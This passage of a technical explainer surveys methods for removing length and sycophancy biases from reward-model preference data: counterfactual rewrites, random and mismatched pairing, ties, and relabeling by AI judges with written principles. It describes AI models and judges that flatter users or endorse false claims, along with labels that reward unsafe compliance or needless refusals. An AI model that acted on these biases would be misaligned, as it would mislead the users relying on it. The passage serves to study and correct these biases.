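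Crome also did better in best-of-N selection. With four responses to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's pick in 14%. With 32, the figures were 45% and 22%, and the rest were ties. This is encouraging because a larger N gives a reward model more opportunities to select a response with an undeservedly high score. But GPT-4 may share some of the biases the method is meant to remove, and none of these tests isolates length or agreement.

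### Features that the rewriter doesn't change

Research on counterfactual training data began before reward models became common, and the results were mixed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested edited examples on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding edited examples helped models generalize, but a similar number of ordinary examples helped just as much. The edited examples could also make models less robust on difficult cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't compare against an equal number of ordinary pairs, which would have shown how much of their improvement came from the rewriting.

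Joshi and He's *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) examined why such data sometimes fails. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite it for the finding that edits which don't target specific features can be ineffective because they lack diversity. They hope to avoid this problem by targeting known biases. But targeted edits provide no direct information about the features they leave unchanged, and they can strengthen the model's reliance on those features.

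Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response is longer and only one has a list. The longer response has the list in 800 pairs and wins 500 of them. In the other 200 pairs, the shorter response has the list, and the longer one wins 100 times. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this data assigns the same bonus, 0.26, to being longer and to having a list.

A developer now adds 80 pairs in which a padded response loses to a shorter one and neither has a list. This brings the length bonus to exactly zero. But lists still predict the winner in the original data, and length no longer accounts for part of that pattern, so the list bonus rises from 0.26 to 0.41. A test of length bias would show none, but a policy trained on this reward model would get a larger reward for writing lists.

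The developer could prevent this by adding rewritten pairs for lists too, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did when they pooled three features. That only works for features the developer has thought of. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured each single-feature correction only on the feature it targeted, so their results don't show whether the models came to rely more on other features.

### Changing the user's opinion instead of the response

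Agreement depends on both the prompt and the response, so a developer can change it by editing the user's opinion in the prompt. This keeps the response's length, style and content the same, whereas editing a response to agree with a false claim also makes the response false.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used this idea in an early attempt to reduce sycophancy, described in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They trained models directly on prompts with correct answers rather than on preference pairs. They turned examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then used a template to introduce a fictional professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim and to ask for the model's view. The correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true.

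Wei and colleagues first asked each model about the claims without including a user's opinion, and removed the claims it got wrong. They reasoned that a model can't learn to separate a claim's truth from the user's opinion if it can't judge the claim correctly in the first place. The correct answers would sometimes match the user's opinion and sometimes not, with no pattern the model could detect.

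They tested the method on Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research that had no correct answer, the models matched the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often after training. They also tested false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, the larger models rejected these sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user did. After training, the models rejected nearly all the sums in both cases, although the training data contained no math.

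The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead began to agree with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model had been guessing, so the filter had kept claims that it didn't really know. A 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically without the filter and was almost perfectly accurate with it. A current model of the same size would know far more than these old models, but the same problem could still arise with claims that are difficult for it.

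A developer could adapt the method to preference pairs. One prompt might say the user thinks the capital of Australia is Canberra, and another that the user thinks it is Sydney. Both prompts get the same two responses, one naming Canberra and one Sydney, and the Canberra response is always labeled better. The response that agrees with the user then wins half the time, as it would after matching. But here it wins whenever the user is right and loses whenever the user is wrong, so these pairs don't train the reward model to penalize agreement with a user who is right.

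Suppose a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss gives the correct answer a bonus of 2. If agreement has no bonus, the average loss is 0.127. If agreement has a bonus of 1, the correct answer leads by 3 points when the user is right and by 1 point when the user is wrong, and the average loss rises to 0.181. A penalty of 1 on agreement raises the loss by the same amount. Training therefore pushes the agreement bonus toward zero, whether it starts out positive or negative, and leaves the bonus for correctness in place.

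The two responses have to make sense after both prompts, which rules out openings such as "Yes, that's right." Many real sycophantic responses contain such phrases, and a developer who wanted to include them would have to edit the responses again. The method also needs claims with known answers, so it can't determine how much a model should agree with someone who asks whether modern art is lazy.

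## Adding ties and responses to the wrong prompt

Rewriting depends on a language model that can change one feature of a response without changing the rest. A developer can also build new pairs by matching responses already in the dataset with prompts they don't answer. Suppose the prompt asks about the benefits of exercise, one response is a plain one-sentence answer, and the other is a long, well-formatted guide to tax returns. The one-sentence answer should rank higher, but a reward model that relies on length or formatting will score the guide higher.

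### Random pairing

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried a method they called random pairing. For each prompt, they labeled the response that had originally lost as chosen over a randomly selected winning response to another prompt. This relies on the losing response being at least an acceptable answer.

Suppose chosen responses are on average 20 words longer than rejected ones. Each new pair uses a rejected response as the winner and a chosen response as the loser, so the new winners are on average 20 words shorter than the new losers. Adding one new pair for each original pair therefore brings the average difference to zero. The same holds for every other feature that depends only on the response's text, and the developer doesn't have to list or measure these features.

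The table compares the original data with the data after random pairing. The last column is the new policy's win rate against the original policy, as judged by language models.

| Dataset | Reward model accuracy | Reward-length correlation | Policy's length in tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 62.5% | 0.72 → 0.35 | 230 → 139 | 49% |
| Stack | 70% → 72.6% | 0.55 → 0.37 | 257 → 256 | 58% |
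| RLCD | 80% → 80% | 0.67 → 0.43 | 94 → 112 | 44% |

Balancing had lowered accuracy by seven to nine points on these datasets, while random pairing didn't lower it at all. But the correlations stayed well above zero, probably because relevance makes many of the new pairs too easy. If relevance alone puts the exercise answer's reward five points ahead, the pair has about 1/75 of the influence of a pair with equal rewards, so it does little to reduce a length bonus.

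The policies were less consistent. On RLCD, the new policy wrote longer answers than the original one even though the correlation had fallen. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the length bonus, which may not have changed.

### RRM's mismatched and neutral pairs

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a method for training a "robust reward model". They distinguish a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and both responses, from artifacts such as length, bold text and stock openings, which depend only on the responses. Ordinary preference data isn't always enough to separate the two.

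Changing the prompt can separate a response's relevance from artifacts such as its length. An answer about exercise should beat a tax guide if the prompt is about exercise and lose to it if the prompt is about taxes. If the prompt is about poetry, the two should tie. Both texts have the same artifacts in all three cases, so the artifacts can't explain why the labels change.

Liu and colleagues built their data as follows:

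1. Shuffle the dataset twice to match each prompt with the responses to two other prompts. Each prompt now has six responses, two of its own and four from elsewhere.
2. Label each of the prompt's own responses as better than each of the other four. This makes eight mismatched pairs.
3. Label the six possible pairs among the other four responses as ties. These are the neutral pairs.
4. Train an ordinary reward model on the original data and run it on a random half of the new pairs. Keep a pair only if the predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the target, which is 0.5 for a neutral pair.
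5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the ones that remain.

The dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so the filter kept about a third of the pairs it checked. It probably also kept more pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, because a reward model with a length bias makes more mistakes when the off-topic response is longer, and the filter keeps the pairs the model gets wrong. This would explain why chosen responses were shorter than rejected ones on average in the final data, although about 60% of chosen responses were the longer of the pair in the original data.

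The reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B, reads both responses together and picks one. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The next table compares the ordinary reward model with RRM when each was used to select better responses or to train a model to produce them. Win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

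| Use of the reward model | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 responses | 50.1% → 53.2% | 3,072 → 1,770 |
| Best of 64 responses | 57.6% → 63.0% | 2,992 → 1,770 |
| DPO | 41.1% → 43.3% | 2,416 → 1,723 |

With a statistical adjustment for length, the DPO policy's win rate rose much more, from 33.5% to 52.5%. The unadjusted gains are small but perhaps more convincing, because automated judges tend to favor longer answers and the RRM answers won more often despite being much shorter. But RRM trained on more than three times as many pairs, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of the new labels.

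The neutral pairs contributed little, and nearly all of the effect seems to have come from the mismatched pairs. Without the neutral pairs, the DPO policy won 43.2% of comparisons instead of 43.3%, and its answers were only one character shorter on average. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, was slightly higher (8.44 against 8.31).

Liu and colleagues also introduced an artifact deliberately by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added the phrase at random to responses in a best-of-N test. The ordinary reward model selected responses with this opening more often than RRM did, although RRM's method does not target that phrase. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the mismatched pairs effective.

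Liu and colleagues claim that the new pairs remove any causal effect of artifacts on the label. This seems too strong, because the original pairs are still in the data. A flexible reward model could fit both the original and new pairs by learning to ignore length when a response is off topic and to reward it when both responses are on topic. A policy in training mostly produces on-topic responses, so it would still be rewarded for length. The shorter answers suggest that this didn't happen much, at least for length.

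RRM is unlikely to reduce agreement bias much, because whether a response agrees with the user depends on the prompt. If a user thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney, a response that confirms this and one that corrects it to Canberra should both be preferred to a guide to tax returns written for another prompt. Only the original labels determine which of the first two is preferred. The new pairs could still reduce stock flattery such as "Great question!", which fits any prompt.

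Some qualities, such as safety, should also count regardless of the prompt. RRM can label an unsafe response as chosen because it is on topic, or label a safe response and an unsafe one as tied. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest filtering the new pairs with a safety model or with AI feedback based on written rules. Accuracy on safety still rose from 78.5% to 83.9% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

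### What a tie does to the scores

RRM's neutral pairs train a reward model to give equal scores to two answers when neither addresses the prompt. Moya and colleagues propose training on ties between two equally good answers to the actual prompt, such as a plain answer and a padded one. The developer picks the winner with a coin flip, or enters the pair twice with opposite labels, without changing the loss function.

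Let m be the padded answer's score minus the plain answer's. Averaged over the two possible labels, the Bradley-Terry loss on a tie is

loss = −½ [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)]

and its slope with respect to m is

slope = ½ [sigmoid(m) − sigmoid(−m)] = ½ tanh(m/2)

The slope is zero when m is zero, so a tie has no effect on a model that already gives both responses the same score. Otherwise, gradient descent moves m toward zero, which shrinks the gap between the scores.

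Suppose the padded answer leads by 2 points. If the coin flip makes it the winner, the loss is 0.127 and training pushes the gap up with a force of 0.119. If the plain answer wins, the loss is 2.127 and training pushes the gap down with a force of 0.881. The average push is 0.381 downward. If each training step changes the gap by the average push at its current size, the gap falls from 2 to 1.62, then 1.28, then 1.00. The push weakens as the gap shrinks and is 0.025 at a gap of 0.1.

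Ties reduce the length bonus more slowly than the counterfactual pairs of the previous section, but they don't turn it into a penalty. In the earlier example, where the longer response won 600 of 1,000 pairs, adding 200 counterfactual pairs removed the bonus and adding 500 turned it into a penalty. Adding 1,000 ties instead gives the longer response 1,100 wins and 900 losses, which lowers the bonus only from 0.41 to 0.20. Adding 4,000 ties lowers it to 0.08. More ties bring it closer to zero, and it can fall below zero only by chance in the coin flips.

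Thornley and colleagues make the same comparison. They add that, unlike counterfactual pairs, ties that differ in many ways can reduce a model's reliance on features nobody has identified, as long as some of the ties differ in those features.

Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce reliance on surface features in log-linear policies, and that the reduction grows with the share of ties in the data. Ties add neither a mean difference nor leakage, and they penalize any weight on a surface feature. The proof assumes that score gaps stay small during training and that a further stability condition holds. Near-ties, where the two answers differ slightly in quality, work almost as well.

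### Tie training on hotel recommendations

In the main language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to recommend one of two hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, star rating, amenities and distance from a convention center. Other fields, such as street number and lobby size, had no effect on its value but correlated almost perfectly with it in the training data. Moya and colleagues tested the model on hotels where these fields were uninformative and on hotels where the correlation was reversed. Ties made up 30% of the datasets with added ties.

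| Training data | Correlation as in training | Fields uninformative | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in these fields | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in these fields | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both tie-trained models had the same amount of data, so extra data can't explain the ten-point difference between them in the last column. A separate experiment with small neural networks also counts against that explanation. Accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

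The best model scored 83% when the irrelevant fields were uninformative and 87% when they were reversed, although a model that ignored those fields should do about equally well in both cases. The best model may have learned a slight preference for hotels that look worse in those fields, or the difference may be noise.

These experiments don't test for length or agreement bias. Thornley and colleagues leave both to future work, along with larger models and real preference data.

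### Choosing which ties to add

A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same score, so selecting ties at random wastes some of the training. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then compare two ways of using it to rank a pool of candidate ties.

The more exact ranking estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much a little weight on the tie would reduce the model's reliance on surface features. They measure reliance as the average squared contribution of those features to the score gap in ordinary pairs. For a log-linear policy, the influence of a tie is proportional to

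tanh(m/2) × alignment

The first factor is the strength of the push. The alignment factor measures whether the push reduces the model's current reliance after training readjusts the weights on the core features. A tie can instead increase that reliance. Suppose a model has a bonus for length and a small penalty on lists, and the padded answer in a tie contains a list. Lowering that answer's score reduces the length bonus but increases the penalty on lists. If lists vary much more than length in the ordinary data, total reliance can rise.

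Influences add up as long as the ties have little total weight, so the best 500 ties to add are the 500 with the highest influence. This also assumes that training on the ordinary pairs has reached its exact optimum. In a log-linear test, the predicted influence had the right sign for 99.8% of ties. For a language model, the influence has to be approximated, which requires a gradient for every tie, an estimate of the loss function's curvature, and a held-out set of ties to stand in for the unknown surface features.

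The ranking that takes less compute uses only the absolute score gap, |m|, so it needs no gradients. Moya and colleagues show that it is the best ranking based on gaps alone if the surface differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary pairs. A tie's expected influence is then proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so a tie with a gap of 2 should help about 3.3 times as much as one with a gap of 1. If the surface differences in the ties vary in unusual ways, a large gap may be a poor guide to a tie's influence.

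The language-model experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was a version of the hotel problem. In the other, the safe response was always better than the unsafe one and usually contained more blue diamond emojis. The researchers made ties by pairing a safe response with a copy that had no emojis. The table gives accuracy when the surface features are uninformative.

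| Ties added | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| 500 chosen at random | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the highest influence | 93.1% | 79.5% |
| 500 with the largest score gaps | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 84.0% |

The ranking that needed fewer resources did about as well as the other on hotels and better on emojis. With the correlation reversed, the 500 ties with the largest gaps gave 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for random ties. On hotels, 300 of these ties did better than 750 random ones. In a single run with the larger Qwen3-4B on hotels, also with the correlation reversed, the 500 ties with the largest gaps gave 62.6%, compared with 27.2% for random ties.

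Some emoji bias remained even with all 2,000 ties. Accuracy was 75.5% when the correlation was reversed, well below the 84.0% when emojis were uninformative. Removing part of the bias also lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on data like the training data, where emojis do predict the winner.

The starting point for training also mattered. The results above come from retraining the original model on the ordinary pairs and the ties together. When the researchers instead continued from the model already trained on the ordinary pairs, using all 2,000 ties raised accuracy on uninformative hotels to 86.9%. But the typical score gap between equally good hotels grew from about 5.2 to 5.7, whereas retraining cut it to 0.7. The continued model evidently got better at the task without relying less on the irrelevant fields, which measuring accuracy alone would not have shown.

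### How anyone knows that two responses are equally good

The ties in these experiments were easy to construct because a formula determined each hotel's value, and deleting an emoji doesn't change an answer's content. Ordinary responses have no such formula, and *Selective Tie Learning* leaves how to construct reliable ties as an open problem.

Thornley and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark two responses as about equally good. They believe some companies already do this but leave the ties out of training. The dataset behind RRM also lacked near-ties, because its creators had deleted pairs with similar scores as likely to be mislabeled. Another suggestion is to have a language model change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then have people or an AI check the result. This has the problems with rewriting described in the previous section, though a small accidental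 change in quality does less harm in a tie than in a pair where one version always loses.

*Style-Debiased DPO* automatically finds ties in data meant to update a model's factual knowledge. It scores whether two responses agree on the fact in question and treats pairs that agree but differ in style as ties. This works for that narrow purpose, but two responses can state the same fact and still differ in clarity or usefulness.

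Labeling near-ties by coin flip favors neither response. Thornley and colleagues argue against having annotators look harder for the slightly better response instead, because surface features are most likely to sway a judge when the real difference is small. The labels would then favor the longer or more flattering response and strengthen the bias.

But the coin flip doesn't protect against a bias in deciding what counts as a tie. Suppose a judge treats padding as worth 0.4 points of quality. When this judge calls a plain and a padded answer equal, the padded one is really 0.4 points worse. A reward model that measures quality correctly can give both the same score only by adding 0.4 points for padding, so training on these ties pulls the length bonus toward 0.4 rather than zero. That still helps if the bonus started out higher. In reply to a reader, Thornley and colleagues accept that ties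 based on careful judgments can't take a model beyond those judgments, though such ties can reduce its reliance on whatever fools a hasty judge.

Ties are harder to construct for agreement than for length. If the user is wrong, a response that corrects the mistake is better than one that endorses it, and labeling them a tie would train the reward model to ignore the error. Ties are more plausible on contested questions, such as whether modern art is lazy, where a response that agrees with the user and one that disagrees can be equally well argued. Training on such pairs should shrink the reward model's general bonus for agreement, and the effect might extend to cases where the user's claim is false. But the judge would have to recognize good arguments on both sides, and the general-purpose language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested usually chose the sycophantic answer to such questions.

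## Relabeling pairs with an AI judge that follows written principles

Relabeling changes a mistaken label, while matching, reweighting and adding ties leave it in place and try to limit its effect. If an annotator chose the padded exercise answer because it looked thorough, someone can reread both answers and reverse the choice. People can do this for a few thousand pairs. For larger datasets, developers can have an AI judge reread the answers, using written principles that define a better response.

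### From a suspect pair to a new label

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a principle for the bias, and test whether the judge applies it consistently.
2. Find the pairs whose labels may reflect the bias.
3. Ask the judge which response is better, without revealing the original label. Show each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders.
4. Keep, reverse, soften or drop the label.

The wording of the principles needs testing because a judge may interpret a vague principle differently from one pair to the next. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a language model score the same responses repeatedly on each criterion. Other models looked for inconsistent scores, revised the wording and tested it on new responses. The researchers also split criteria that covered two opposite faults, so that overly harsh and overly soft feedback got separate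 scores.

Checking only the pairs in which a much longer response won, where length bias is most likely, can create the opposite bias. Suppose 1,000 pairs all have correct labels, the longer response won 500 of them, and the judge errs at random on 10% of the pairs it checks. If it checks only the 500 pairs that the longer response won, it will reverse 50 correct labels and leave the longer response with 450 wins. The length bonus then falls from zero to −0.20. If the judge also checks the pairs that the shorter response won, its random errors in the two groups cancel out.

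*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that language-model judges can favor the response that comes first, the longer response, and responses from models similar to themselves. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds addresses the preference for the first response. Suppose the judge gives response A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, and their average is 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 62%. If coming first adds a fixed amount to a response's log-odds, averaging removes that amount exactly. Averaging does not correct a preference for long or agreeable responses, because a response is just as long and agreeable in either order.

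If the judge clearly supports the original label, the developer keeps it, and if the judge clearly supports the other response, the developer reverses it. A probability of 62% is too close for either. Softening replaces the label with the probability q that A is better, and the loss becomes

loss = −[q log sigmoid(m) + (1 − q) log sigmoid(−m)]

where m is A's score minus B's. This loss is lowest when sigmoid(m) equals q, which here means a gap of 0.49. An ordinary label would keep pushing the gap up. A tie is the special case in which q is 0.5. Dropping the pair instead removes its influence altogether.

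### A principle for length and one for agreement

A length principle shouldn't tell the judge to prefer the shorter response, because that would swap one bias for another. It should ask what the extra text contributes. For example:

> Choose the response that better meets the user's request. Count extra text in a response's favor only if the user needs it, such as a missing step, a relevant fact or a warning that would change what the user does. Give no credit for repetition, general remarks or restating the question. If the request calls for a long answer, count missing material against a short one. If the responses are equally useful, answer "equal."

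The exercise pair is a close case under this principle. The question asks about benefits, and both answers name the same three. The long answer's advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day is useful but doesn't answer the question, so a judge could reasonably choose the short answer or call the two equal. To get a firm verdict, a developer would have to state in the principle whether useful extra information counts in an answer's favor.

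Agreement is often warranted, so a principle for it has to ask whether the user's claim is true:

> State the claim that the user makes or implies. If there is none, judge the responses on their other merits. Before comparing the responses, decide whether the claim is true, false or open to reasonable disagreement. If you don't know, answer "unknown." If the claim is true, prefer the response that accepts it, and give no credit for needless objections. If it is false, prefer the response that corrects it, even if the other is warmer. If it is open to disagreement, judge the accuracy and the quality of the arguments, and ignore which side each response takes.

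It is probably safer to ask the judge about the claim in a separate query that leaves out both responses and the user's opinion, such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" A persuasive wrong answer then can't influence the verdict. Wei and colleagues used a similar check to remove claims that their models couldn't judge correctly.

Gaebler and colleagues detect undue agreement without needing to know the truth. Their grader rewrites the prompt to remove the user's opinion, gets a new response from the same model, and compares the two responses. If a user says they love a poem and the model rates it 4 out of 5, but rates it 2 when the prompt omits that remark, the two-point shift toward the user's opinion counts as sycophancy. Differences in tone or length don't count.

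An earlier version of this criterion looked for praise, but the researchers abandoned that version because praise can be deserved. They also score shifts away from the user's opinion, which they call "performative independence." This score would catch a correction that had gone too far. But a model could pass both tests by giving the same wrong answer every time, so the comparison doesn't replace checking the claim. The comparison also requires access to the model that wrote the response, and for an old dataset that model may no longer exist.

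### From Constitutional AI to mixed labeling

Researchers first used AI judges with written principles to create preference labels rather than correct existing ones. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed a language model a conversation, two responses and one of 16 principles, mostly about avoiding harm, and asked it to choose between the responses. Its probabilities for the two options became soft labels for training a reward model. Labels for helpfulness still came from people. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. For labels in this range, the score gap that minimizes the loss above is at most 0.41. The overall approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

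Newer projects often combine human and AI labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2026), Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled 40 million preference pairs. People verified the labels on a smaller set, and language models used this guidance to curate the rest. The researchers then trained eight reward models on 26 million selected pairs. They aimed to improve the labels in general, so the quality of the models doesn't show how much length or agreement bias the curation removed.

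The principles have also become much longer. Gaebler and colleagues gave their judges Claude's full constitution, Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave. Each judge wrote two or three sentences explaining which of several responses best fit the document, then chose that response. They repeated this with the remaining responses to produce a full ranking.

### Finding suspect pairs through the features that predict labels

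A program can find pairs with a large difference in length, but a developer may not know which other features to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds them from the data:

1. Convert both responses to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network learns to describe each difference with a few features from a limited set, in this case about four out of 32.
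3. Show a language model five pairs with high values for a feature and ask what distinguishes the responses. Keep the description only if it also predicts the feature's values on other pairs.
4. Use logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held fixed.

Across seven datasets, using the features to predict labels gave, on average, 67% of the improvement over chance that a reward model gave. In one dataset where annotators had explained their choices, about 60% of their reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method therefore identifies a good part of what determines the labels, though a short description never fully captures a feature.

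In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues looked at pairs with high values of this feature and found that one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly preferred the less safe response.

The researchers then reversed the labels on the pairs with the highest values and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B. With the original labels, the model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 was 8.9%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Safety accuracy rose as they reversed more labels, reaching 46.2% at 1,000 pairs. Accuracy on the other categories stayed within the original model's margin of error.

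This is strong evidence that reversing a fairly small number of labels can undo a specific bias. But the experiment tested a bias against refusing unsafe requests, not length or agreement bias. The feature's value alone also determined which labels to reverse, with no AI judge deciding each pair. That rule works best at the top of the ranking, where the refusals are clearly right. Further down, it could reward needless refusals, as the reversed labels did in *Patterning in Practice*. A judge with a principle about when to refuse could separate the right refusals from the needless ones.

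The method could help find length bias. In the 2026 version of the paper, Movva and colleagues note that features resembling length appear when the regression doesn't control for length. Agreement bias is harder to find because the embeddings cover only the responses, so they can reveal flattering phrases but not whether a response endorses what the user said. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, where agreement with a false claim is easiest to identify.

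A feature's strong effect on the labels isn't enough reason to reverse them. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as center or left-leaning. The annotators had reason to reject those responses, and reversing their choices would have made the data worse.

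### When the judge has the bias too

An AI judge can add the bias it is supposed to remove. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges on opinionated questions, the models chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Suppose a developer replaced human labels like these with a judge's, and the sycophantic answer's win rate rose from 50% to 80%. In a reward model whose only input was agreement, the bonus for agreeing would rise from zero to 1.39.

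These judges date from 2024 and 2025. The experiment didn't test whether a written principle would reduce the bias. The questions had no settled answers, so the result doesn't show how often a judge would choose an answer that endorsed a clearly false claim.

The experiment by Gaebler and colleagues is closer to the procedure described here, because they gave their judges (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. Some of the data were poems and mathematical solutions that the user claimed to like or dislike. For each one, the judge ranked five pieces of feedback, whose ratings of the work ranged from 1 to 5.

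To find out which qualities led judges to rank a response higher, the researchers turned the constitution into 329 scored criteria and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. They then fitted a reward equal to a weighted sum of the scores. In this model, the probability that a judge chooses a response from those remaining is proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

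The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. With the other scores held fixed, Gemma's rankings favored sycophantic feedback even though the prompt contained a document that discourages it. The paper's discussion gives the direction of these weights but not their size, so Gemma's bias may be small. Each model also produced its own scores on the criteria, and the weight on one criterion depends on which related criteria are in the regression. The result still shows that putting a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee labels that match it.

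A shorter principle might work better, because the constitution covers hundreds of behaviors and a judge that has to weigh all of them may give little attention to sycophancy. A developer can test a judge before using it by showing it the Canberra and Sydney responses twice, once with a user who believes the answer is Canberra and once with a user who believes it is Sydney. A good judge picks Canberra both times. If the judge picks Sydney more often when the user believes it, the difference measures its agreement bias. A similar test for length would use pairs in which one response is a copy of the other with padding added.

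### Correcting a visible weight

An ordinary reward model spreads its preference for agreement across millions of parameters, where a developer can't easily find it. In a weighted sum, sycophancy has its own number, and the developer can change it without new labels. Gaebler and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

new reward = old reward − b × s × (sycophancy score + performative independence score)

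Here b sets the strength of the penalty, and s is the standard deviation of the old reward across the candidate responses. Suppose the old reward for a sycophantic response is one standard deviation higher than for an independent response. The sycophantic response has a sycophancy score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and all the other scores in the penalty are zero. At b = 1, the penalty is two standard deviations, so the independent response now leads by one standard deviation.

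The researchers used each new reward to select the best candidate response to every prompt in a separate set, then fine-tuned the model on those responses. They measured how much higher the model rated the same text when the user claimed to like it than when the user claimed to dislike it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced this gap in all three models. It also reduced the gap for written arguments, although the sycophancy training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained even when avoiding sycophancy took priority over everything else. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to grading errors, which can give a sycophantic response a low sycophancy score and allow it to be selected.

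Another option is to restrict the signs of the weights when fitting the reward. The labels still determine how much each criterion matters, but an undesirable behavior can never raise the reward. For Gemma, this rules out the positive weight on sycophancy. It doesn't guarantee a penalty, since the weight can still be zero.

Both options correct the reward but not the labels. A developer who needs corrected pairs, for example to train with DPO, could score both responses with the new reward and reverse or soften the label when the rejected response scores higher. The new labels would be only as good as the criteria and their scores.

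A reward of this kind can also block some biases because it can't represent them. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered job-recommendation labels to favor gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned much of this bias, while those trained with the weighted sums learned little. The discrimination criterion measures whether gender changes the recommendation but not which gender benefits, so it can't directly reward a stereotype. The sycophancy criterion, however, measures whether a response leans toward the user, so biased labels can give it a positive weight.

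### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Human labels can correct an AI judge without anyone identifying its biases first. Xia and colleagues developed a version of DPO for a large set of pairs with AI labels and a small set with both AI and human labels. The small set shows how far the judge departs from people, and the method subtracts that difference from the loss:

corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labeled pairs − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

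The second average runs over the pairs with both labels. The weight w adjusts for differences in how the two sets of responses were written. If the model behind the large set is twice as likely as the model behind the small set to produce each response in a pair, w is 4. If the same model wrote both sets, w is always 1.

Let m be the longer response's score minus the shorter one's. If the judge chose the longer response and a person chose the shorter, the loss on the judge's label minus the loss on the person's label is −m. The correction subtracts this difference, which adds m to the total loss, so training lowers the longer response's score relative to the shorter one's. The correction raises it if the judge chose the shorter response and the person chose the longer, and is zero if their labels match.

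Suppose the judge prefers the longer response in 70% of pairs and people prefer it in 55%. A model whose only input is length, trained on the AI labels alone, would give the longer response a bonus of 0.85. The correction removes the 15-point difference and lowers the bonus to 0.20, the same as training on human labels alone. If the judge and people both labeled 500 pairs and disagreed on a quarter of them, the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about four points.

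The bonus of 0.20 remains because the method treats human preferences as correct, so it removes only the length or agreement bias that the judge adds to any bias people already have. For relabeling, the human labels would have to come from careful annotators who follow the same principles and check the user's claims.

Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the trained policy can be than the best one. Apart from constant factors, the limit is

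√(v/N) + √(v × d/n) + √d × (error in the weights w)

where N is the number of AI-labeled pairs, n is the number with human labels, d is the rate at which the two kinds of label disagree, and v measures the complexity of the set of policies that training can choose from. A good judge makes each human label go further. If d is 10%, the middle term is as small as it would be with ten times as many human labels and no help from the judge. If d is 40%, the factor is only 2.5.

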